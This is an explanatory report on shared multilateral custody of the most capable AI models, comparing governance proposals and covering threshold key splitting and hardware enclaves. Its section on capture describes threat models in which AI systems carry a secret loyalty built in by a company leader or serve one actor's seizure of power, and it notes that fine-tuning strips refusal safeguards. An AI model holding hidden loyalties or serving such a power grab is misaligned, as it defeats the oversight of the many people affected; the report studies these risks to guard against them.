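# Shared multilateral custody of the most capable AI models

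## Between open release and control by one actor

Shared custody of an AI model is an arrangement in which several states or institutions jointly hold a highly capable model, so that using, changing or releasing it requires the consent of several independent parties. Its supporters offer it as a middle path between publishing a powerful model for anyone to download and keeping it, which are roughly the two choices a developer has today. Nobody can take back a published model if it turns out to be dangerous. If the developer keeps the model, one company, or the government with power over that company, has sole control of it. How well shared custody could work depends on both cryptographic and political details, which are easy to confuse.

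### Weights, training and running

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called model weights, that determine how the model turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers arrive at the weights by training, in which a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data, repeatedly measuring how far its output is from a target and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Running the model doesn't change the weights. Computers use them to calculate an output each time a user makes a request.

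Training a model takes vastly more computation than any single use of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that the Chinese company Alibaba used about 4.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train one model from July 2025. The model has 235 billion weights and uses 22 billion of them to produce each token (a word or a piece of a word). By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes two operations per weight used, which here is about 4.4 × 10¹⁰ per token. Alibaba would therefore have to generate about a hundred trillion tokens before running the model had taken as much computation as training it. At two bytes per weight, the model's file is 470 gigabytes and fits on a portable hard drive.

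The weights are the main thing to guard because anyone who obtains them and has enough computers can run and alter the model without having paid to train it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The standard definition of "open source" also requires a full account of the training data, which none of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with. A developer that sells access over the internet keeps the weights on machines it controls, so it can turn customers away, watch for misuse, fix faults or withdraw the model. It loses these powers once it publishes the weights. *Beyond the binary* (2025), a paper by the European think tank CFG, describes open-weight models as having "no undo button", since people can copy the weights and pass them on indefinitely.

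Built-in safeguards do not solve the problem, because someone who holds a model's weights can remove them. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for, say, help with a weapon, but the tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. A little further training on new data, known as fine-tuning, can make the model stop refusing. CFG notes that this takes little money or effort, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident in ways that standard tests don't detect.

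### Who holds the strongest models

At the end of 2026, the strongest models belong to a few American companies, which keep the weights private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among publicly available models on December 3. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag in hacking skills is longer, at six to seven months, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry). These figures cover only models that the public can use. Anthropic and OpenAI also have far more powerful unreleased models, according to company insiders and others interviewed for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The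 real gap is therefore probably larger, though outsiders cannot measure by how much.

### The fear of proliferation

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors whom nobody can then restrain. The best-known general argument for fearing it predates current models and does not depend on AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and people cannot put a drawn ball back.

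Bostrom's main illustration is a history in which a piece of glass, some metal and a battery were enough to make a nuclear weapon. The first physicist to discover this could not have kept it secret for long, because others would have discovered it independently, and warning colleagues off the subject would have meant telling them why. A ban on physics would have made people guess at the reason. Eventually, a great many people would have been able to destroy a city.

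Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even at great personal cost. Such people are rare, but a widely available capability would still reach some of them. For illustration, if one person in a million would use a destructive capability and ten million people have it, the expected number of users is ten. Bostrom leaves open whether any possible technology would by default destroy the civilization that invents it, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that none would.

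People who oppose releasing the most capable models think published weights could lead to this situation. A model that could guide someone with ordinary training through making a pathogen would play roughly the same role in biology as the glass and battery do in the thought experiment. CFG conceded in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating that as evidence of safety. Some capabilities have spread since then. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that a skill at building cyberattacks, which their employer, Anthropic, had restricted to selected defenders, reached a poorly safeguarded Chinese open-weight model about five months later.

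One of Bostrom's partial remedies is close to custody. Because DNA synthesis machines could be dangerous in the wrong hands, a society could have a small number of closely monitored providers sell synthesis as a service instead of letting anyone buy a machine. Applied to AI, this would mean that a provider keeps a model's weights and sells access to its outputs. That also makes the provider very powerful, which raises the fear of control by one actor.

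### The fear of capture

Capture here means that one party or a small group gains sole effective control of a model that several parties were meant to hold jointly. The same fear applies just as much to a model that one company or government has held from the start.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the work of a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the argument in detail. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, and those people could refuse. AI systems that outperform top human experts would remove the need for them. Forethought identifies three ways in which this could help a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company to seize power, including in an established democracy:

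- AI systems could replace human staff and obey one leader openly. This is most worrying in the military.
- AI systems could have a secret loyalty. A chief executive might instruct the company's AI workforce to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models, which would build it into the one after, until some of them ran weapons.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the best systems, and so to millions of tireless experts in strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking.

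All three depend on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, when Forethought was writing. They could arise even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want. Among other measures, Forethought advises developers to share capabilities with several independent parties, and governments to avoid a single centralized project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

MacAskill and rosehadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, consider what would happen if the first project to build AI of general human ability improved it too fast for anyone else to catch up. That project might become, in effect, a world government. If a company ran it, power would by default rest with the chief executive or with corporate rules that nobody designed for governing people. The company's government could step in, as the US government did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw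 two models, but it would then hold the power itself. MacAskill and rosehadshar therefore prefer a project run by several governments, which could oppose any member that turned authoritarian. They hold this view weakly and describe the note as work in progress.

They support it with a toy calculation. Suppose each government has a 20% chance of being led by someone who would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If four such governments must all agree before the attempt can succeed, the chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that the governments go wrong independently of one another, and the result depends heavily on how many of them must actually agree. The chance that at least three of the four are willing is about 2.7%, and the chance that at least two are willing is about 18%, barely below the 20% for a single government. If any one member could seize the model alone, for example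 because the computers were on its territory, the chance that at least one would want to is 59%, and the joint project would be worse than none. The number of governments that sign therefore matters less than whether the arrangement actually prevents any of them from acting without the rest.

### Five powers over a model

"Control" of a model is too broad a term for deciding whether an arrangement does this, because it covers at least five powers. An agreement could give each power to different parties or require a different number of consents for each.

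- Holding the weights means having the file in usable form. A custodian, meaning a state or institution with part of the control over a jointly held model, might instead have only a fragment of the file, or an encrypted copy and part of the key.
- Authorizing use means deciding who may run the model and for what. Anthropic already sets different rules for different users of a single model. As Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, everyone can use the version with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in those fields must apply for the other.
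- Changing the model covers fine-tuning, removing or adding safeguards, and using the model to help build a later one. A hidden loyalty would enter here.
- Stopping the model means being able to halt the computers that run it, whether or not the other parties agree.
- Owning the proceeds means having a claim on the money or other benefits that the model brings in.

Investors can have a stake in an AI company's proceeds without controlling its models, as Anthropic's share structure shows. The company's filing to go public creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each public share carries a vote, but seven people, including the chief executive, control 50.1% of the voting power (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). A buyer of public shares has a stake in the proceeds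 but no power to obtain the weights, admit a user, retrain the model or switch it off. A treaty that promised every country a share of the income from a model could leave all of them in the same position.

The powers are harder to separate in practice than on paper. A party that has the complete weights and enough computers of its own can run the model for anyone it likes, alter it, and ignore an order to stop. It can also keep the revenue unless someone can force it to pay. Rules about the other four powers then depend on that party choosing to follow them. A party that can only stop the computers can veto their use, but it doesn't get a copy of the model that it could run elsewhere.

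This report therefore discusses who holds the weights early on, right after the existing proposals and what each would put under shared control. One technique splits the key to an encrypted model among the custodians, and another lets them run a model that none of them holds whole. The report then covers the power to stop a model and the location of the computers, which matters because the host state (the country where they are) can send in police or soldiers regardless of what the agreement says. Next, it covers the voting rules for authorizing use and dividing access and benefits.

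Even perfect security for the model file might not keep the capability from spreading, because outsiders can imitate a model from its answers or train an equal of their own. Joint control of today's model is also worth little if one party trains the next one alone. The remaining questions are political. One is whether the custodians would themselves become a cartel, as some who would rather guard against capture by publishing the weights argue. Another is why a company or government that now has all five powers would agree to give any of them up.

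## The proposals and what each would hold in common

Under most proposals for joint control of advanced AI, several states would found an organization to train its own model, rather than share custody of one that a company already has. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the work that people can do. These plans tend to describe the organization at length and the custody of the model's weights in a line or two, if at all. An international agreement to halt superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would leave no new model to hold.

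### One permitted developer for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most restrictive design, in which the consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Any other training run above a set amount of computation would be illegal. Member states would order cloud-computing companies, whose machines almost all AI developers use, to block larger runs. They would also stop exports of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue as before.

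Every state could join. The United States and China might lead with a first group of supporters, provided they promised early on that others could join. Members would not receive the model. Researchers from around the world would work at one heavily guarded site in a neutral location, or perhaps at a handful of coordinated laboratories, on computers not connected to the internet. They would begin with models about as capable as the best of 2023, try to build versions that were provably safe, and move on to stronger ones only if they succeeded. Member states would get the results, such as a new medicine, and later a share of the wealth from general-purpose systems. Hausenloy and colleagues also propose that the consortium vet its research before researchers in member countries could see it.

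The members would jointly own an institution that would hold the whole model. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that pairs MAGIC with a global cap on computation, describes the result as democratic oversight of AI development. How democratic it would be depends on who appoints the director and how the members vote, and Hausenloy and colleagues give no rule for either. They also set aside the political feasibility of the ban and the laws needed to enforce it. The missing governance rules seem more serious to me than these omissions, because the ban would make the institution more valuable to capture.

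 Whoever controlled the site would have the only advanced AI in the world, with no competitor outside to offset it.

A plan for multi-sovereign deterrence accepts most of this and adds a defense against the institution itself. An international organization would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few sites far from cities, supervise all frontier development there, hold the models and monitor what states did with them. A large enough minority of members could switch the computers off, and a state with the means could attack them as a last resort.

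The plan is also the harshest toward outsiders. States such as France and the United Kingdom would announce in advance that building AGI outside a common framework threatened their security. If a country went ahead, they would escalate from trade restrictions to sabotage and, in the extreme case, missile strikes. The threat would deter a country only if it believed a government would risk war with a nuclear power over a data center.

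### Coalitions around the United States

Two other designs assume that the United States won't join a project it cannot lead. The philosopher William MacAskill set out the more detailed one, "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Intelsat was an organization of states that built and owned a global satellite network, and its members held shares in it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) had already argued that Intelsat was a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, because the main uses of AGI will probably be commercial.

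The project would have nine founding states. Five (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are included because making advanced chips depends on their industries. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance to chipmaking, to make China more likely to join. Taiwan and China could buy in later as ordinary members, as could companies, though companies would get no vote. He concedes that the founding group doesn't represent the world and is unjust to most of it, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any international control.

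The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, in order to get far enough ahead of everyone else to slow down at dangerous moments. The project would own the resulting models.

In MacAskill's summary, members would ban all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty at the end of his note would in effect set up a licensing system. A member could allow a training run of more than 10²⁷ operations if the project approved it and could verify that the new model would not be able to automate much of AI research. That threshold is about two hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for the Alibaba model.

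A country that stays out of the project would be "in good standing" if it trained nothing above the threshold without permission and didn't attack members. Countries in good standing would share 10% of the project's equity, half of it divided equally among them and half by population. They could also buy limited access to the models and trade in AI products. Members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty, but the countries would have no means of enforcing that promise. All other countries outside the project would lose all AI-related trade.

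A short passage on security makes this a custody proposal. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them without two-thirds of the founders. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches. MacAskill explains that the United States might otherwise seize the data centers once AGI existed. The draft treaty includes neither the divided weights nor the kill switches. It provides only that the project owns the models and that half of its computers are on American soil, so governments that signed it as it stands would have joint ownership without the mechanism meant to protect it.

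MacAskill calls the note work in progress, from a line of research he doesn't plan to continue, and expects it to be "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". According to Forethought's notes to the text, he has become more hesitant about the whole idea since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI research by AI systems will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI do what they intend. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly.

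Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar list of countries but distributes power among them very differently. His public-private partnership would include the United States, allies such as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the leading AI companies. He considers giving each state a veto, giving each state one vote, and weighting votes by contribution, but expects the US government to reject all three for fear of gridlock or being outvoted. He thinks Washington would more likely make the decisions and notify or consult the others. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them.

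The allies would still have some leverage because they make chips and chipmaking machines that the project needs, and they could threaten to leave. But if an ally left, it would stop supplying money and chips, and the model would stay where it was. Belfield compares the arrangement to the Joint Strike Fighter, a US-led warplane program in which a country's contribution determined how much technology it received and how soon.

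Belfield would allow outside developers, but the project would get the newest chips first and perhaps eventually be their only buyer, leaving other companies with older ones. He thinks adversaries, above all China, are unlikely to be able to join because the risk of espionage would be too high. The project might still show them edited risk assessments or allow inspections, to reassure them that nobody was preparing a surprise attack.

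Belfield describes two ways of giving participants access. In one, they use the model over the internet and the weights stay with the project. In the other, the project sends the weights to a licensed company or agency in each participating country, which can adapt the model and sell access to it. He likens this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under inspection. The comparison understates the risk of the second option, because a power station uses up its fuel and low-enriched uranium needs much more work before it can go into a bomb, whereas a copy of the weights is the complete model. Each licensed country would in practice gain all five powers over its copy, subject only to monitoring. Washington could then no longer cut off an ally, but if five countries had full copies, each would be the sole holder of its own, and a thief would need to succeed against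 only one of them.

Belfield compares the project he proposes with a private one and a purely national one. He ranks his first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second for security, behind the national project, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments. The ranking on misuse depends on whether allies can restrain a government that has both the model and the final say.

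### A partnership without either superpower

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" pool their resources and train frontier models themselves. These countries have substantial talent, data and computers, but each is too small to keep up with the United States and China. The paper is concerned more with who will depend on the strongest models than with what those models might do. If a bridge power relies on foreign AI, the supplier can raise the price, limit the service or cut it off, but if it refuses foreign AI, its economy and armed forces fall behind.

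The partnership would have a few core research sites and an appointed leadership with considerable independence from member governments. Companies in member countries would adapt the shared models for their own customers. The proposal would not ban development outside the partnership or penalize non-member countries, some of which could take part as research partners.

Whether this group could reach the frontier is doubtful. The *Blueprint*'s own figures for October 2025 give the G7 countries other than the United States about 79,000 top-end AI chips or their equivalent, about 7% of the American total of 1,079,000. Members would also have to buy most of their new chips from American companies. Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China, but that count includes people who left for American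 laboratories years ago and would have to be persuaded to return. They also argue that the group could not rely on copying the leaders, because governments will stop the release of the best open-weight models and the gap will grow. At the time, they put the gap at about three months for some capabilities. Raschka's figure of 93 days in December 2026 suggests that the gap had not grown much a year later, at least among models the public can use.

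The *Blueprint* leaves nearly everything about custody open. According to an endnote, the founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for members, release them openly or do something else. A project that might publish its weights is not designed to prevent proliferation. Abecassis and colleagues even count it as a benefit that members with different interests would find it hard to withhold the technology from others, which someone who fears a black ball would consider a defect. The partnership would instead address the other problem by giving the world a third center of advanced AI that neither Washington nor Beijing controlled.

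### Spreading the shares instead

The main rival to these designs leaves the model with a company and spreads that company's ownership. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more corporations develop AGI under the laws of their home country, while people, funds and governments worldwide buy their shares. In Bostrom's illustration, anyone can buy shares with one vote each, but only citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI can buy shares with 10 or 1,000 votes. The host government would promise not to nationalize the company but could still block a dangerous product. Competing companies could continue as they do now, or governments could suppress them in favor of one.

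Bostrom describes this proposal as close to the status quo and doesn't claim great confidence in it. Much of his case is practical. A treaty organization would take years to set up and need enormous sums from governments, while AI companies already exist and have private funding. Those companies would resist losing their work to a new public body. An international staff, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, would be hard to screen for spies. Shareholding also discourages sabotage and seizure, because a rival country's elite has less to gain from sabotaging a company it partly owns, and American investors would fight an attempt by their own government to seize it.

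He also argues that property law is sturdier than a treaty. In the United States, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, and the other party has no remedy in American courts. But the Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue to enforce both requirements. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war. Congress ended that cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to develop the bomb again at great expense.

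This argument is good on money but weaker on control, as another of Bostrom's examples shows. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, and the US Army seized them after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million, which they have refused ever since because they want the land. Compensation might satisfy an investor who loses a share of an AI company, but it would not satisfy a government that fears what someone else will do with the model. The host can also take control without seizing anything. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, the company's owners kept their shares.

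Bostrom's case on fairness has a similar limit, because he compares his design, share ownership, with a purely American project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. He calculates that a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96 worldwide, while share ownership would score perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The same calculation gives about 0.91 for a project owned equally by everyone in MacAskill's nine founding states, who make up about 9% of humanity, so the two designs are roughly tied on this measure.

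He grants that an intergovernmental body might seem more legitimate, that taxes on a company go mainly to its host country, and that China might be more willing to give up its own projects for a joint one than for an American firm. He also suggests putting data centers in several countries and giving a group of foreign states keys that would let them jointly shut the centers down. A company that did this would have one of the main safeguards of shared custody without a treaty. Present-day shareholding is far from such shared control, as the concentration of votes at Anthropic shows.

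### Which of them divide control

Only Intelsat for AGI would divide control of the weights among states, and only if the technology allows it. The deterrence plan would divide the power to stop the computers. MAGIC's members would share the benefits and oversight of an institution that holds everything. Belfield's partners would share costs, access and advice, and the *Blueprint*'s members would share research, money and access. Bostrom's shareholders would share profits and some votes. The table compares the six designs on the five powers over a model.

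| Design | Holding the weights | Authorizing use | Changing the model | Stopping the model | Owning the proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The consortium, whole | The consortium | The consortium | The consortium | Member states |
| Multi-sovereign deterrence plan | The international organization, whole | The organization, which monitors all use | The organization | The organization, or a large minority of members | Members share the technology |
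| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, in encrypted parts, if feasible | The project, by a special majority | A hired company, within limits the project sets | Leaders of all founding states | Shareholders, with 10% for outsiders in good standing |
| Belfield's allied partnership | The project in the United States; perhaps full copies for licensed allies | The US government, after consultation | The project; perhaps licensed allies | The US government, except for allies' copies | Participants, with most going to the United States |
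| *Blueprint* partnership | For the founders to decide; perhaps everyone | For the founders to decide | The partnership and members' companies | No specific provision | Member states, through licenses |
| Open Global Investment | The company | The company, within the law | The company | The company or its host; perhaps a group of states with keys | Shareholders, and the host through taxes |

The proposals, even Intelsat for AGI, are weakest in the column on changing the model. MacAskill's draft treaty would let the project forbid any AI that is loyal to a single country or person. But the hired company would do the training, and in ordinary training the developer's computers work with the weights in usable form. Dividing an encrypted file among nine governments protects the model after training, but it doesn't let them verify that the company, or an official with influence over it, didn't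 build in a hidden loyalty before handing the file over.

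## Splitting the key to an encrypted model

MacAskill's note for Forethought includes a one-line rule that two-thirds of the nine founders must agree to decrypt the weights. He doesn't specify whether each founder would hold a piece of the file or a piece of the key that unlocks it. Splitting the key is easier, because the key to a 470-gigabyte model can be 32 bytes long. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key in 1979.

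### Encrypting the weights

Encryption uses a secret number, the key, to scramble a file so that only someone with the key can restore it. A 32-byte key is one of about 10⁷⁷ possible numbers, far too many for anyone to try.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that encrypts a model's weights, which are stored in large tables of numbers called tensors. The software encrypts each tensor with its own random key, then encrypts all of those keys with one master key and stores the encrypted keys in the file. Someone who copies the file without the master key can read the names and dimensions of the tensors, which reveal something about the model's design, but can't read the weights.

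In this format, a server can hold the master key and release it to users who meet the owner's conditions. Under shared custody, no single server could hold the master key, because whoever ran the server would have the model, so the founders would have to split the key. Each founder could keep a copy of the encrypted file, so destroying one data center would not destroy the model.

### Dividing the master key

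Shamir's method, a threshold scheme, divides a secret among several holders so that a set number of them can recover it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. The method relies on the fact that two points are needed to determine a straight line.

Suppose Canada, Germany and Japan want any two of them to be able to open a model together, and the key is 5. To keep the numbers small, the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means replacing every result with its remainder after division by 17.

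1. A computer picks a random slope from 0 to 16, say 3. This gives the line 5 + 3x, whose height at x = 0 is the key.
2. Canada receives the height at x = 1, which is 8. Germany receives the height at x = 2, which is 11, and Japan the height at x = 3, which is 14.
3. Later, Canada and Japan combine their shares. The line rises by 14 − 8 = 6 over two steps, so its slope is 3. One step back from Canada's 8 is 5, the key.

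Canada can't learn anything about the key from its share alone. A key of 0 with a slope of 8 would give Canada the same share, and so would a key of 16 with a slope of 9, since 16 + 9 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible keys produces Canada's share with exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so Canada can only guess the key, even with a faster computer.

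To require k holders, the computer uses a curve with k − 1 random coefficients in place of the line:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here s is the key and p is a prime number larger than any possible key. Any k points determine the curve, while k − 1 points leave every value of s equally likely. MacAskill's rule requires two-thirds of the nine founders, so k is six and the curve has five random coefficients. Any six founders could open the model, and any four could prevent this by refusing.

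The founders can also renew their shares, in case a thief is collecting them one at a time over several years. In the small example, they add a random line that is zero at x = 0, such as 4x. Canada's share becomes 12, Germany's 2 and Japan's 9. Any two of the new shares still give 5, but Canada's old share and Japan's new one give 16, which is the wrong key. The holders have to delete their old shares, because enough of them would still reveal the key.

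Splitting the key does not protect against anyone who already had the key or the weights. The computer that split the key held all of it, and the company that trained the model had the unencrypted weights. The founders could generate the key inside a sealed device that they had all inspected, but it would be much harder to verify that the company had deleted every earlier copy of the weights.

### Theft and deadlock

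A higher threshold makes theft harder and deadlock more likely. The table shows the probabilities of theft and deadlock at different thresholds, assuming that each of the nine founders independently has a 10% chance of letting a thief get its share and a 10% chance of refusing to use it when the others want to open the model.

| Shares needed, out of nine | Chance that a thief gets enough | Chance that refusals block opening |
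|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | One in a billion |
| 3 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 9 | One in a billion | 61% |

A threshold of one is equivalent to giving every founder a full copy of the model, much as Belfield's second option would do for licensed allies. MacAskill's threshold of six reduces the risk of theft by a factor of almost ten thousand but carries a deadlock risk of just under 1%. That risk rises to 8.6% if each founder has a 20% chance of refusing. Permanently losing four shares would be worse than four refusals, because nobody could ever open the model again unless the key survived somewhere else.

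These figures are too optimistic because they assume that the risk to each share is independent. The founders would probably buy their security equipment from the same few suppliers, so one flaw could expose every share. Even a 1% chance of such a flaw would raise the risk of theft to at least 1%, more than 150 times the figure in the table.

Founders would also refuse in groups. The five that already share intelligence would need only one more country to open the model, and the four from the chipmaking supply chain are exactly enough to block it. A dispute between the United States and those four could therefore immediately cause a deadlock. The calculation also doesn't cover six governments agreeing to misuse the model, which they could do without stealing anything. Giving each founder one share fits badly with a plan that gives the United States 52% of the votes.

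### The internet's root key

A threshold arrangement has for years protected the root key, which is used to sign the root zone, the top level of the domain name system. This system is the internet's directory, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Signatures made with the root key let computers detect forged entries. The *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) from ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the directory, calls this key the global trust anchor for the system of signatures.

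IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets two thresholds. Using the root key takes three of seven "crypto officers". Recovering the master key that encrypts its backups takes five of the seven people who hold shares of it. The officers and key-share holders must come from separate organizations unaffiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary that operates the key, or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Once a year, each key-share holder must prove that they still have their share. The device that generates the master key exports it only in shares, so no person or organization ever holds all of it.

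The root key stays inside sealed devices called hardware security modules. *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (CircleID, 2023) describes how staff take these modules out of safes in locked rooms and follow a detailed script while witnesses initial each step. The officers' smart cards stay on the premises in deposit boxes, and each officer keeps the metal key to one box. Every card has the same PIN, which IANA prints in its public policy, so security depends on the locks and the people in the room.

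Two disruptions in 2020 tested the arrangement. On February 11, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, California, staff found that a faulty security mechanism was blocking access to a safe (IANA, *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). Davies told participants that the ceremony might move to a replica facility in Virginia (*Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020). Instead, a locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock (The Register, 2020). On February 15, Davies announced that the safe was open and rescheduled the ceremony for about three days after its original time (*Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, 2020).

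The pandemic was a more serious problem because it kept the officers from traveling. The signatures expire, and Domain Incite reported that the checks would have started failing in July without another ceremony. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, four officers sent their deposit-box keys to staff, who stood in for them in April. The staff produced signatures for the next nine months instead of the usual three.

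So ICANN avoided deadlock by relaxing the separation that the threshold was meant to enforce. For that ceremony, ICANN itself held four box keys, one more than it needed. The officers consented, ICANN announced the change in advance, and it seems to have caused no harm. The custodians of an AI model might face the same pressure in an emergency, but a government that received the others' shares for safekeeping could open the model and copy it before returning the shares.

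Another limit is that both facilities are in the United States, whose government could drill a safe as the locksmith did. That matters less for the root key than it would for a model, because the internet's operators can replace a stolen root key, but nobody can recall a stolen model. The root key is also used inside the sealed device a few times a year, while a model has to run day and night on large numbers of chips.

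### Weights in memory

Before a computer can run an encrypted model, it has to decrypt the weights. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that on an ordinary server, the machine's operator or someone with physical access to it can then read the weights in memory. This is the main weakness of splitting the key. If six founders agreed to open the model for an afternoon of medical research, the operator could copy the weights while they were decrypted and later run the model without the founders.

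The usual remedy is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a hardware-protected area designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the signature depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip.

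Combined with a divided key, it could work like this:

1. The nine founders agree on the exact software that will run the model. It answers requests but has no function for exporting the weights.
2. The operator starts that software in an enclave. The chip calculates a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone changes the software.
3. Each founder sends the enclave a fresh random number. The chip signs the hash together with that number, so the operator can't reuse an old attestation.
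4. Each founder checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the hash against the software they agreed on. If both match, it can send its share over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.
5. Once six shares arrive, the software reconstructs the master key and decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

Chip makers already document most of this for a model with one owner. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the company that supplies the model encrypts it and sets the conditions for releasing the key. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires the system to withhold the key if any part of the evidence does not match. Under shared custody, each founder would apply the same test before sending its share of the key.

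An attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If the approved software allowed remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in and take the weights without changing the hash. The founders would have to inspect the source code line by line, and build the software from it themselves to confirm that they got the same hash. Their consent would also cover only the start of a session. To keep control after that, they could approve only software that erases the key after a set period, such as a week, and needs the shares again to continue.

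### What the protection costs

Enclaves slow a model down, but not by much if engineers configure them well. Asad and Grunseid, of the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, ran the same models with and without protection on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. A model with 229 billion weights, about the size of the Alibaba model, lost roughly 1.5% of its speed on four chips and 3% on eight. With standard software and poor settings, the loss was 30–40%, largely because each command sent to a protected chip adds a small fixed delay. Bundling the commands removes most of that delay.

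Measurements on the older H100 chip vary more. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found losses of 4–8%, which shrank as the chip handled more work at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found losses of 11.5–20.2% with many simultaneous users. Even a 20.2% loss seems worth accepting to keep the weights from the operator, if the protection holds. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and did not test security.

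Asad and Grunseid also trained models inside enclaves, with an overhead of 10–13%. Protected training could keep the developer from getting readable weights before anyone splits the key, but they tested it on a single machine, and the strongest models are trained on huge clusters. They did not measure traffic between machines, which they expect to be structurally harder to protect.

### Enclaves shared by two organizations

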